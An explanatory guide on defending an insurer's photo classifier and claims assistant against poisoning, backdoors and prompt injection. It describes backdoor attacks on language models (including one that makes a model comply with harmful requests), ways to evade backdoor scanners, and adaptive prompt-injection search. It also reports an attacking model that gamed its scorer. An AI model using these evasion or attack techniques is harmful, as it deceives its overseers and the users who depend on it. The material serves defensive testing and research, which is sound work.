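Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

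Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted each model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but this did not weaken the effect.

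A share that small makes spot checks nearly useless. The largest models read about 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were of similar length, there were about 155 million of them. The chance that a random sample of *k* documents contains at least one of the 250 is approximately

1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)ᵏ

If about 1.6 in every million training documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer would need to read about 430,000 documents to have an even chance of seeing a poisoned one, and might not recognise it.

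The team found the same pattern with a backdoor more harmful than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared, and success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

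The study assumed that the attacker's documents would reach the training set, so it does not show how many would get past a developer's filters. It also did not test image classifiers or models above 13 billion parameters, so it does not establish that 249 photographs are safe for the insurer. But if image classifiers behave similarly, collecting more honest claims would protect the insurer less than it might expect.

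### Finding poisoned pictures by their activations

For classifiers, activation clustering can find some poisoned training examples that a person would miss. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes a version of it. The insurer trains its classifier on the suspect photographs. It then runs each photograph through the classifier and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the classifier uses to make its final decision.

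The toolbox takes one class at a time, such as all the photographs labelled "genuine". By default, it compresses each photograph's activations into a list of ten numbers, *a*ᵢ, and divides the photographs into two groups with a method called k-means. This looks for two centres, *c*₁ and *c*₂, that lie as close as possible to the photographs:

minimise the sum over all photographs *i* of min(‖*a*ᵢ − *c*₁‖², ‖*a*ᵢ − *c*₂‖²)

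The model labels photographs of real damage "genuine" because of how the damage looks, but gives poisoned photographs the same label because of the trigger. The poisoned photographs therefore often produce different activations and fall into a separate group. The toolbox flags the smaller group by default, and an investigator can look at those photographs, delete any that are poisoned, and retrain the model.

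However, k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, where the smaller group might contain photographs taken at night. If only a few photographs are poisoned, the method may separate day from night and leave the poisoned ones spread across both groups. Poisoned data without a trigger may also be too similar to clean data to form a group. The method therefore works best against a clumsy attacker who adds many photographs with the same trigger.

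### Reconstructing the trigger

The insurer cannot use activation clustering on a classifier it bought ready-made, because it doesn't have the training data. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the model and some clean pictures. It relies on a backdoor being a shortcut to a particular label. Making a clean model label every picture "cat" should require changing a large area of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor for "cat", a small patch should be enough.

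1. For a class *t*, the program looks for a patch that makes the model assign every clean picture to *t*. The patch consists of a mask *m*, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel from 0 to 1, and a pattern *Δ*, which supplies the new colours.
2. It adjusts both by following the gradient, so as to

   minimise over *m* and *Δ* the average of ℓ(*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*Δ*), *t*) + *λ*‖*m*‖₁

The average runs over the clean pictures *x*. The first term is the model's error in giving the answer *t*, and the second is the size of the mask, weighted by *λ*. The method repeats this for every class, records each mask's size, *L*ₜ = ‖*m*‖₁, and checks whether any mask is abnormally small compared with the others.

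The last step uses the median size *M*, and the median distance from it, *D* = median of |*L*ₜ − *M*|. The anomaly index of class *t* is

|*L*ₜ − *M*| / (1.4826 *D*)

The constant makes the scale comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. If ten classes have mask sizes of 90, 94, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 20, the median is 99 and *D* is 5.5. The class with the mask size of 20 has an index of 9.7 and is almost certainly worth investigating.

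The insurer's check for doctored photographs has only two classes, "genuine" and "doctored". The two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so each mask has an index of 0.67 and the test can never flag either. The insurer would have to compare the mask sizes with those from similar classifiers that it knows to be clean.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to test how well such methods work. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

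Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models, but it can be slow. One contest allowed ten minutes to scan each model, and the models were ones that locate several objects in a picture. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed 50 hours on average because they had to try many combinations of object, class and position. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, dropped unpromising combinations early and finished in a few hundred seconds. It classified 94% of 594 models correctly, compared with 61% for adapted versions of older scanners.

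The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked well on small models when a team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect.

Many false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to label any image with grass as "cow", and a scanner will find a small green patch that works like a trigger, although nobody planted it. The teams developed ways to tell such accidents from real backdoors, which helps in judging whether a supplier is dishonest. The distinction matters less for the insurer's security, since an attacker who discovers an accidental shortcut can use it too.

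TrojAI also produced evidence against its own best method, gradient-based trigger reconstruction. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington studied why following the gradient leads to the trigger, then designed a backdoor, GRASP, that avoids the cause. GRASP evaded reconstruction without losing effectiveness as an attack.

### Scanners for language models

A trigger for a language model can be a phrase of any length, so trying every possible trigger is impossible. BAIT, from the Purdue team, looks for the attacker's intended output instead. If poisoned training has taught a model a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence should make the rest very likely, even after harmless prompts. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, extends it with the most likely next tokens, and flags the model if it finds a sequence that stays highly probable.

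The backdoor detector BAIT scored 0.98 on average across 125 models, while older methods scored 0.61. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. In TrojAI's final contest for language models, BAIT and the best detectors from three other teams all scored 1.0.

That contest included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier contest with smaller language models, less reliable backdoors caused a median loss of under 0.05, so the effect is not universal. It is still worrying, because an attacker who can send several emails doesn't need a reliable trigger.

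This helps explain why Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis" despite the perfect scores. The contest used fixed triggers and fixed outputs, but attackers can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The programme also did not test models with more than seven billion parameters.

Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner lets a model generate text freely, since the model may repeat pieces of the poisoned text it memorised, then searches the output for a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised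 no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

The scanner depends on the model's output showing signs of poisoning, which does not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Comparing the suspect model with a second model made that text stand out, so the weak signal was still of some use.

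Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to read part of the trigger from the parameters without running the suspect model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate was a token from the real trigger. Khilar ran this test on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which are both tiny by current standards. The method failed when Khilar trained the backdoor to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the parameters.

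These results concern models whose parameters the user can examine. If the insurer rents its language model through an online service, it cannot run Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's method and has to rely on the supplier. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the main remedy for a downloaded model that Microsoft's scanner flags is to discard it, because the scanner does not repair models.

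### How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer

A clean result from ModelScan or Picklescan means the scanner recognised no dangerous instructions in the file. These scanners don't test the model's behaviour. A backdoored model saved in safetensors contains no instructions to find, so it can pass every scanner of this kind. The result also applies only to the exact file scanned, so the insurer should record the file's hash and refuse to load any file with the same name but a different hash.

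A clean result from a backdoor scanner is worth more, but how much depends on the kinds of backdoor that an attacker might use. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a probability *q* of 1% that a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the scanner detects a share *s* of backdoors and raises no false alarms, the probability after a clean scan is

*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

At Microsoft's detection rate of 36 in 41, a clean scan lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. But that rate applies only to fixed-output backdoors. If half of all real backdoors are of a kind the scanner never detects, the overall detection rate *s* is only 44% and the probability falls to 0.56%. Nobody knows the true proportion, since the models in these tests came from researchers, not criminals.

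The attacker also partly controls the proportion. He can download a public scanner, run it on his own model, and keep changing the model until it passes, as Khilar did. The insurer could use several scanners that work in different ways, so the attacker would have to evade all of them. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, but their performance on new kinds of model varied.

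## How a model is attacked before release, and what a pass proves

A model with no backdoor can still accept a doctored photograph or follow malicious instructions in a repair bill. The insurer's testers have to attack both of its models to find out how easily this happens, using an isolated copy of the system that cannot reach real accounts. They should first write a plan that describes the attacker, including his time and knowledge of the system, because a 2% success rate is reassuring if he had a month and full knowledge but much less so if he had ten minutes.

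### The test plan

The plan states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access to the model and budget. The goal must be specific enough for a tester to check whether an attack achieved it. "Make the assistant misbehave" is too vague, but anyone can check "make the assistant enter the wrong amount on a payment form" by comparing the form with the bill.

| | Photograph classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
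| Goal | A doctored photograph gets the label "genuine" | The wrong amount appears on the payment form |
| Knowledge | The model's design and parameters | The assistant's instructions and the checks around it |
| Access | Gradients | The text of each answer |
| Budget | 40 steps from each of 10 starting points | 800 tries for each type of bill |

Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's score for every possible answer and those who see only the final label or text, which is all a claimant would normally get.

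The insurer should still test its classifier with white-box access, because weaker attacks can make it look more robust than it is. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training to produce a classifier that scored 46% under their strongest white-box attacks, but more than 64% against attackers without direct access to the model. A real attacker may narrow that gap by building a good substitute for the insurer's model.

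The budget for a test attack is harder to set. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for a research paper, but the insurer might reasonably assume that nobody will rent a cluster to steal £500. It can then test with a smaller budget, as long as it records that budget and doesn't claim more than the test supports.

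### Projected gradient descent on a photograph

For classifiers, the standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent. It changes a picture in small steps, each of which increases the model's error, and never lets any pixel move far from its original value:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*x*ᵗ, *y*; *θ*)))

Here *x*ᵗ is the picture after *t* steps, *y* is the correct label, *θ* is the set of model parameters and ℓ is the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the error. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, *α*. The function Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than *ε* from its original value or left the valid range of brightness.

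Suppose the insurer's testers start with a doctored photograph that the classifier correctly labels "doctored". Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the testers set *ε* to 8 and *α* to 2. They add a little random noise within the limit and take one step. Three of the picture's values might change like this:

| Original value | Value after noise | Sign of gradient | After the step | After Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
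| 120 | 127 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 60 | − | 58 | 58 |
| 254 | 254 | + | 256 | 255 |

The first value can't exceed 128 because that is eight above the original, and the third can't exceed 255 because nothing is brighter.

These changes are too small for most people to notice, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to change. If we ignore the few that Π pulls back, one step raises the model's error by approximately *α* times the sum of the gradients' sizes. If *α* is 2 and the average size is 0.000001, the increase is 2 × 150,528 × 0.000001, or about 0.30.

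For a typical classifier, the error is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability it assigns to the correct label. If the classifier starts out 81% confident that the photograph is doctored, its error is 0.21. The first step raises the error to 0.51 and so lowers the confidence to 60%. A second step of the same size would reduce the confidence to 44%, and the classifier would label the photograph "genuine". In practice, the gradient changes as the picture does, so the program recalculates it at every step.

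A run can get stuck on a picture that fools the model less than others within the same limit, so testers repeat the attack from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of pictures and found that the final errors were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their pictures were tiny, and later defences hid the gradient without removing the weakness, so the insurer should treat this attack as the minimum test.

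It also tests only tiny changes, so the testers need a second set of photographs that people have edited with ordinary software, photographed from a screen or saved at low quality.

### The four-step loop for language models

This method works poorly on text, because a word can't be adjusted by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. GCG, a gradient attack for language models, instead estimates which replacement words would help. It normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still consider such attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text.

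All the attacks in their study repeat the same four steps:

1. **Propose.** Write one or more candidate texts.
2. **Score.** Give each candidate to the system and measure how close it came to the goal.
3. **Select.** Keep the promising candidates.
4. **Update.** Use what the scores revealed to change how the next candidates are written.

Scoring is the hardest step to get right. If a tester records only whether the assistant put the wrong amount on the form, all failed attacks get the same score and the search is no better than guessing. A bill that left the assistant uncertain between two amounts should score higher than one it handled normally, because a small change to the first bill might make the attack succeed.

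In the version of the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used against agents, one language model sees earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new candidates at a time. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The program sorts past attempts into a grid by length and how much they differ from one another, and keeps only the best in each cell. This stops the search from spending its whole budget on variations of one idea.

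The median number of queries before the first success was 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with the MELON defence. These medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several fresh starts would probably find more attacks than one long run would.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The attacking model proposes a text, sees the response and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each example and used the scores to adjust the attacking model's parameters. They also gave it the explanation of how each defence worked from that defence's paper. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker failed at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them, so a tester who had stopped early would have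 reported that the defence held.

Contestants in the team's competition wrote their own texts and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Shorter successful texts scored more, so contestants had a reason to keep improving them. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios that the search also covered. The best succeeded in 75% and the search in 69%, ahead of the other two people. A small company may therefore get less from one average tester than from a program, though a large and varied group of testers still does best.

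### What no successes in 300 tries allows

Suppose the insurer's testers make 300 independent tries and none succeeds. The true success rate *p* could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, statisticians ask which value of *p* would produce a clean run only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

This is the rule of three, which gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/*n* after *n* tries without a success. Drug researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove a drug is harmless, and suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the bound can also overstate a risk, because it depends on the size of the trial. The insurer's true rate might be 1% or one in a million,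 and 300 tries without a success are too few to tell which.

The difference matters because, at a rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. To limit that probability to 5%, the insurer would need to show that *p* was below about 0.05%. That takes roughly 5,840 test attempts without a success, or 58 for every try the attacker might make.

Tries are often not independent, either. If the testers write 30 bills and run each ten times, they have 300 results from only 30 ideas. In the worst case, all ten runs of a bill turn out the same way, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. If one person wrote all 30 bills, the testers learn little about what someone more inventive would write.

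On one task in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with the guardrail PromptGuard in place. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model weaker. The rate may have risen because contestants who had found a successful text kept submitting shorter versions of it, so a few persistent people could raise it. It would have been useful to also report how many different people succeeded.

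### Why fixed test sets make models look safer than they are

Many developers test with a published collection of old attacks, which takes little effort and lets them compare two models on the same material. But developers also train models to resist the attacks in the collection, sometimes unintentionally, because the texts are all over the internet. A low attack success rate may then show only that the model recognises those texts.

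MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search beat the defense in 96% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues still used AgentDojo's tasks and simulated tools for their own attacks, so a benchmark can remain useful after its attack texts are outdated.

The insurer can check its own fixes for the same problem. Suppose its testers find 30 bills that fool the assistant. They hold back ten and give the other 20 to the developers, who change the assistant until it resists all 20. If six of the ten still fool it, the developers have mostly taught the assistant to recognise particular bills. The testers then need new bills for the next round, because the developers have learned something from the ten as well.

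### The open-source tools

Eleven free tools cover most of this work. The first six in the table mainly test classifiers and other conventional models, and the rest test language models and agents.

| Tool | Takes in | Does | Reports | Developed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | A model and labelled examples | Runs attacks and defences | Altered inputs and the model's answers | IBM, now under the Linux Foundation |
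| Foolbox | A classifier and pictures | Tries changes of several sizes | Altered pictures and which ones succeeded | Researchers in Tübingen |
| CleverHans | A classifier and inputs | Runs standard versions of known attacks | Altered inputs | Academic and industry researchers |
| Counterfit | A model or online prediction service | Runs other libraries' attacks from one command line | A record of the attempts | Microsoft |
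| Armory | A model, a defence and a scenario | Repeats the same attack under fixed conditions | Performance with and without the attack | DARPA's GARD programme |
| Dioptra | A model, data and an experiment plan | Runs experiments and tracks their settings | Results that others can reproduce | NIST |
| garak | A language model or chat service | Sends prompts and checks the answers | Failure rates and full logs | NVIDIA and volunteers |
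| PyRIT | A target, a goal, and models to attack and grade | Attacks in one message or a whole conversation | Conversations and scores | Microsoft |
| promptfoo | Prompts, test data, models and scoring rules | Runs tests on an application | Scores for each test | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI |
| Inspect | Tasks, an agent and a scoring method | Runs custom evaluations | Scores and transcripts | UK AI Security Institute |
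| AgentDojo | An agent and an attack | Simulates office, travel and banking work | Tasks completed and attacks that succeeded | Researchers at ETH Zurich |

Of the tools for conventional models, IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (ART) covers the widest range of attacks. It lists evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, which cover most of the threats to the insurer's classifier. Armory builds on ART. According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers repeat an attack exactly and then vary the conditions to see whether a defence works beyond the case its inventor tried. The GARD programme also published APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors.

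GARD's contributions include a set of flawed defences, called "test dummies", that Google Research collected so that people could practise finding the faults. The insurer could give one to its testers before they start on the claims assistant. If they can't break a defence that others have already broken, their failure to break the assistant is very weak evidence that it is secure.

An abandoned tool tests only for old attacks, so the insurer should check who maintains each one. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* recorded the last change to ART's code in December 2025. Version 1.20.0 had added newer object-detection models and dropped support for two old frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. CleverHans and Counterfit both predate the current generation of language models, and Microsoft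 built PyRIT because Counterfit did not suit generative AI. The mathematics of projected gradient descent hasn't changed since 2017, so an old tool for testing classifiers is less of a problem than an old collection of prompts.

Another concern is that OpenAI, which sells models, now owns promptfoo, a popular tool for judging OpenAI's models and its competitors'. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (Webster and D'Angelo) puts the tool's users at more than 350,000 developers. Promptfoo's founders promised that it would stay open source after OpenAI bought the company. OpenAI (2026) now recommends promptfoo to customers of its Evals product, which it is closing. NVIDIA and Microsoft are in a similar position with garak and PyRIT. Anyone can read promptfoo's code and keep an independent copy under its licence, which offers some protection, but somebody else would have to maintain that copy.

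Testing tools can have security flaws too. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10, in ART versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads pickle files without explicitly enabling PyTorch's restricted loader, which only recent PyTorch versions use by default. The insurer should therefore scan a downloaded model before giving it to ART.

### One run of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

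The insurer's testers collect 500 doctored photographs that the classifier did not see in training. They load the classifier in PyTorch and wrap it in an ART object that specifies the picture size, the number of classes, the valid brightness range and how to calculate the error. ART can then get both predictions and gradients from the model.

Next, before attacking the photographs, they record the classifier's answers on them. Suppose it labels 460 of them "doctored" and wrongly accepts the other 40. Those 40 need no attack but are still worth reporting, since a claimant could benefit from any of them.

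The testers choose projected gradient descent and enter the settings from their plan: a limit of 8 brightness levels, steps of 2, 40 steps and 10 random starts. ART returns an altered copy of each photograph. The classifier now labels only 140 of the original 460 "doctored", so the attack success rate is 320/460, or about 70%.

ART leaves the testers to decide whether that is acceptable. If the rate had been 2%, they would first have to rule out a broken test. One simple check is to raise the limit until the attack can turn the photograph into almost anything. The success rate should then reach 100%. If it doesn't, the gradient is probably missing or misleading, a fault Athalye and colleagues found in seven defences in 2018. The testers can also try an attack that uses no gradients. If this weaker attack does better than the white-box one, the white-box test is faulty.

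Finally, they repeat the run with limits of 2, 4 and 16 levels. A chart of the results is more useful than a single figure, because the choice of 8 was arbitrary. They save the settings and altered photographs so that they can test the next version of the classifier in the same way.

### One run of garak

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a tool that can test either a language model on its own or a complete service behind a web address. The insurer should test the complete service, since customers' emails reach the model only through it. In garak's terms, the system under test is a generator, a probe supplies the hostile prompts, and a detector checks the answers for a particular kind of failure.

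By default, garak runs all its probes. Many of them test for insults, malware or false claims. The insurer may care about these problems, but testing for them doesn't show whether the assistant can lose the insurer money. The insurer's testers therefore select the prompt-injection probes and add their own probe containing hostile repair bills. They also write a detector that compares the amount in the assistant's answer with the amount on the bill.

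1. The program sends each prompt several times, because a language model may answer differently each time. NVIDIA's guide gives ten as the default, so 84 bills would produce 840 answers.
2. The detector marks each answer as a hit, meaning that the attack worked, or a pass.
3. For each probe and detector, garak prints the number of passes out of the total. A line showing 812 out of 840 means that 28 answers were hits, or 3.3%. Even one hit makes the result a "FAIL".
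4. It saves every prompt and answer in a report and lists the hits in a separate file, so the testers can read exactly what went wrong.

The overall rate can hide how much repetition helps an attacker. garak's reference documentation therefore includes a measure called hit@*k*, the share of prompts that produced at least one hit in *k* answers. In its example, hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. Only one answer in five was bad, but an attacker who sent any of those prompts five times would have succeeded.

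The program can also add a confidence interval by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the results to see how much the rate varies. This works well when the results include both hits and passes. A plain bootstrap fails when there are no hits, because every sample from 300 passes contains only passes, so the rule of three works better in that case.

Another score compares the model with a reference set of models. garak's maintainers choose recent models of different sizes for this set, with no more than two from one supplier. If the reference models pass 60% of the tests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model that passes 80% scores +2. That is an excellent score, although one attack in five still works. The insurer might use the score to help choose a supplier, but shouldn't use it to decide whether the assistant is ready for customers.

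NVIDIA includes a dummy generator that always returns an empty answer. It would pass almost any test for harmful text but be useless to customers. The insurer should therefore also run ordinary bills through the assistant, which takes a few minutes, and report how many it handles correctly alongside the attack results.

### How often graders make mistakes

Every figure so far depends on the detector or grader being right. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research checked whether this held for four tools. These were garak, PyRIT, Giskard (which adapts its tests to a written description of the application) and Meta's CyberSecEval (which mainly looks for insecure or malicious code). The team ran about 5,000 prompts against four language models and labelled more than 1,000 of the answers by hand.

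| Scanner | Prompts | Jailbreak success reported for GPT-4o | Largest margin of error in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | 55% | 26.4% |
| PyRIT | 330 | 9% | 22.7% |
| Giskard | 190 | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | 48.6% | 19.8% |

The same model looked seven times as vulnerable to jailbreaks when scanned with garak as with Giskard. The scanners used different prompts and graders, so neither figure is simply wrong, but a supplier could choose the more favorable one. Any report of a success rate should include the scanner's name and version.

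Brokman and colleagues report that garak's largest margin of error corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Some of the study's other margins, of 0.2% or less for a group of only 41 prompts, are hard to interpret because one mistaken prompt would amount to 2.4%. The results also come from late 2024 versions of the scanners, so they are better evidence that graders need checking than of which scanner is best today.

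Some of the mistakes came from simple word matching. One grader treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model was offering to produce unethical material. Another missed a successful attack because the answer lacked a colon. Graders that use a language model did better on the whole but made stranger mistakes. One counted an answer as a refusal even though it also contained the forbidden information. In another case, a scanner invented a requirement that the application could not meet, then marked a proper refusal as a failure.

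Missed attacks weaken the rule of three. If a grader misses a share *m* of successful attacks, the bound after *n* tries with no reported success becomes

*p* ≤ 3 / (*n*(1 − *m*))

With 300 tries and a grader that misses 37%, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have an 80% chance of success instead of 63%.

An attacking program can also learn to score well without exposing a real weakness. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against the StruQ defence, it got a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Some tests use models both to attack and to judge the results, and garak's documentation warns that such tests may miss successful attacks if the same model has more than one role.

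The insurer can avoid most of these mistakes when the goal is a payment. Ordinary code can check whether money reached a dummy account, so nobody has to interpret the assistant's words. AgentDojo similarly checks what the agent did in the simulated office. These checks aren't perfect, since the contest's organisers still needed human judges for some disputed results. For goals that require judgement, such as whether a reply revealed a medical detail, the testers should label a few hundred answers themselves and measure the grader's error rate. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes the same kind of check for garak's detectors, though language models supply some of the labels.

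### When a result expires

A new version of a model can be more vulnerable to attack than the old one. NVIDIA's guide compares an early GPT-3 model with a later version of ChatGPT, using prompts that hide an instruction in an unusual text encoding, and ChatGPT was much more vulnerable. The guide doesn't explain the result, but the likely reason is that the older model could not decode most of the instructions. Similarly, an upgrade that makes the claims assistant better at reading messy handwriting might also let it read hostile text that it used to miss.

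Changing supplier has a larger effect. In Brokman and colleagues' tests, garak's code-generation attacks succeeded 46% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 82% of the time against Mistral Small, so a tester can infer almost nothing about one model from a result for the other.

The same can happen with a new tool. Suppose the assistant passes 6,000 tests with hostile bills, and the insurer then lets it search the web for car part prices. None of those tests included a hostile web page. The assistant can now also send information out in its search terms, so the testers need to add a new goal to their plan as well as new attacks.

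The scanner changes too. If garak's maintainers add 20 probes and the failure rate of the insurer's assistant doubles, the assistant may be no worse than before. The testers can find out by running the old probes on the new version of the assistant and the new probes on the old version, so they need to keep copies of the old probes and the old version. This comparison may be impossible when a supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice.

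Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat after every change. At 2p a try, the 5,840 tries would cost about £117. Skilled human testers cost far more and get bored testing the same assistant, so the insurer might bring them in only for a new model or a tool that can move money.

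## Detecting attacks on a running system

Tests before release cover only the attacks the testers thought of, so the insurer also has to watch for attacks once customers are using the system. A runtime detector looks for signs of an attack and raises an alarm or blocks the request. The main difficulty is that attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones.

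### What a defender can observe

| Record | Example from the insurer | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A photograph unlike any in past claims | An altered picture |
| Output | A reply containing another customer's address | Stolen data |
| Confidence score | Dozens of photographs rated 51% "genuine" | Someone looking for the point where the label changes |
| Sequence of queries | 60 nearly identical photographs from one account | Repeated probing |
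| Tool call | A request to open an unrelated claim | Prompt injection |
| Failed call | Several refused payments in an hour | An attacker still refining an attack |

The insurer can use the classifier's confidence scores even if it never shows them to customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier detector that counts how often an account submits pictures for which the classifier's two most likely answers are almost tied. Honest customers rarely submit such pictures repeatedly, but an attacker who changes a picture little by little has to pass through these near-ties.

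Failed calls are easy to overlook because a refused payment costs the insurer nothing. David C recommends monitoring them because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so the insurer may see the failures early enough to act. He adds that defenders need to know what normal use looks like. A mistyped claim number can also cause a refused payment, so two refusals a day across all customers may mean nothing, while 30 from one account are worth investigating.

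### Statistical tests for unusual inputs

Alibi Detect, an open-source Python library, has tests for unusual inputs, adversarial examples and drift (gradual changes in the data). One of its tests for adversarial examples uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it.

1. The developers train the autoencoder on normal photographs until the classifier gives each rebuilt copy nearly the same answer as the original.
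2. When a new photograph *x* arrives, the classifier scores both *x* and its rebuilt copy *x*′.
3. The program measures how far apart the two answers are:

   *D* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) · ln(*f*ᵢ(*x*) / *f*ᵢ(*x*′))

   where *f*ᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *i*.
4. It flags the photograph if *D* is above a threshold, which the developers might set so that 1% of normal photographs exceed it.

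Rebuilding a picture tends to remove the tiny changes that make an adversarial example work, so a large difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the rebuilt copy can indicate an attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, measures this difference. If the classifier is 90% confident that a normal photograph is genuine and 85% confident about the copy, *D* is about 0.01. If its confidence drops from 90% to 20%, *D* is about 1.15 and the photograph should probably be checked.

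Drift tests compare groups of inputs. For example, the library can compare the brightness of this month's photographs with last year's and calculate how unlikely the difference would be by chance. A new phone camera or a hailstorm could also cause such a difference, so a drift alarm is weak evidence of an attack. It is still useful before the insurer retrains its classifier, because someone can inspect the unusual photographs first.

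These tests are much weaker against an attacker who knows about them. Nasr and colleagues point out that earlier research on image models showed an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. In response, some researchers stopped judging images one by one and tried to detect the process of making an adversarial example.

### Comparing a user's successive queries

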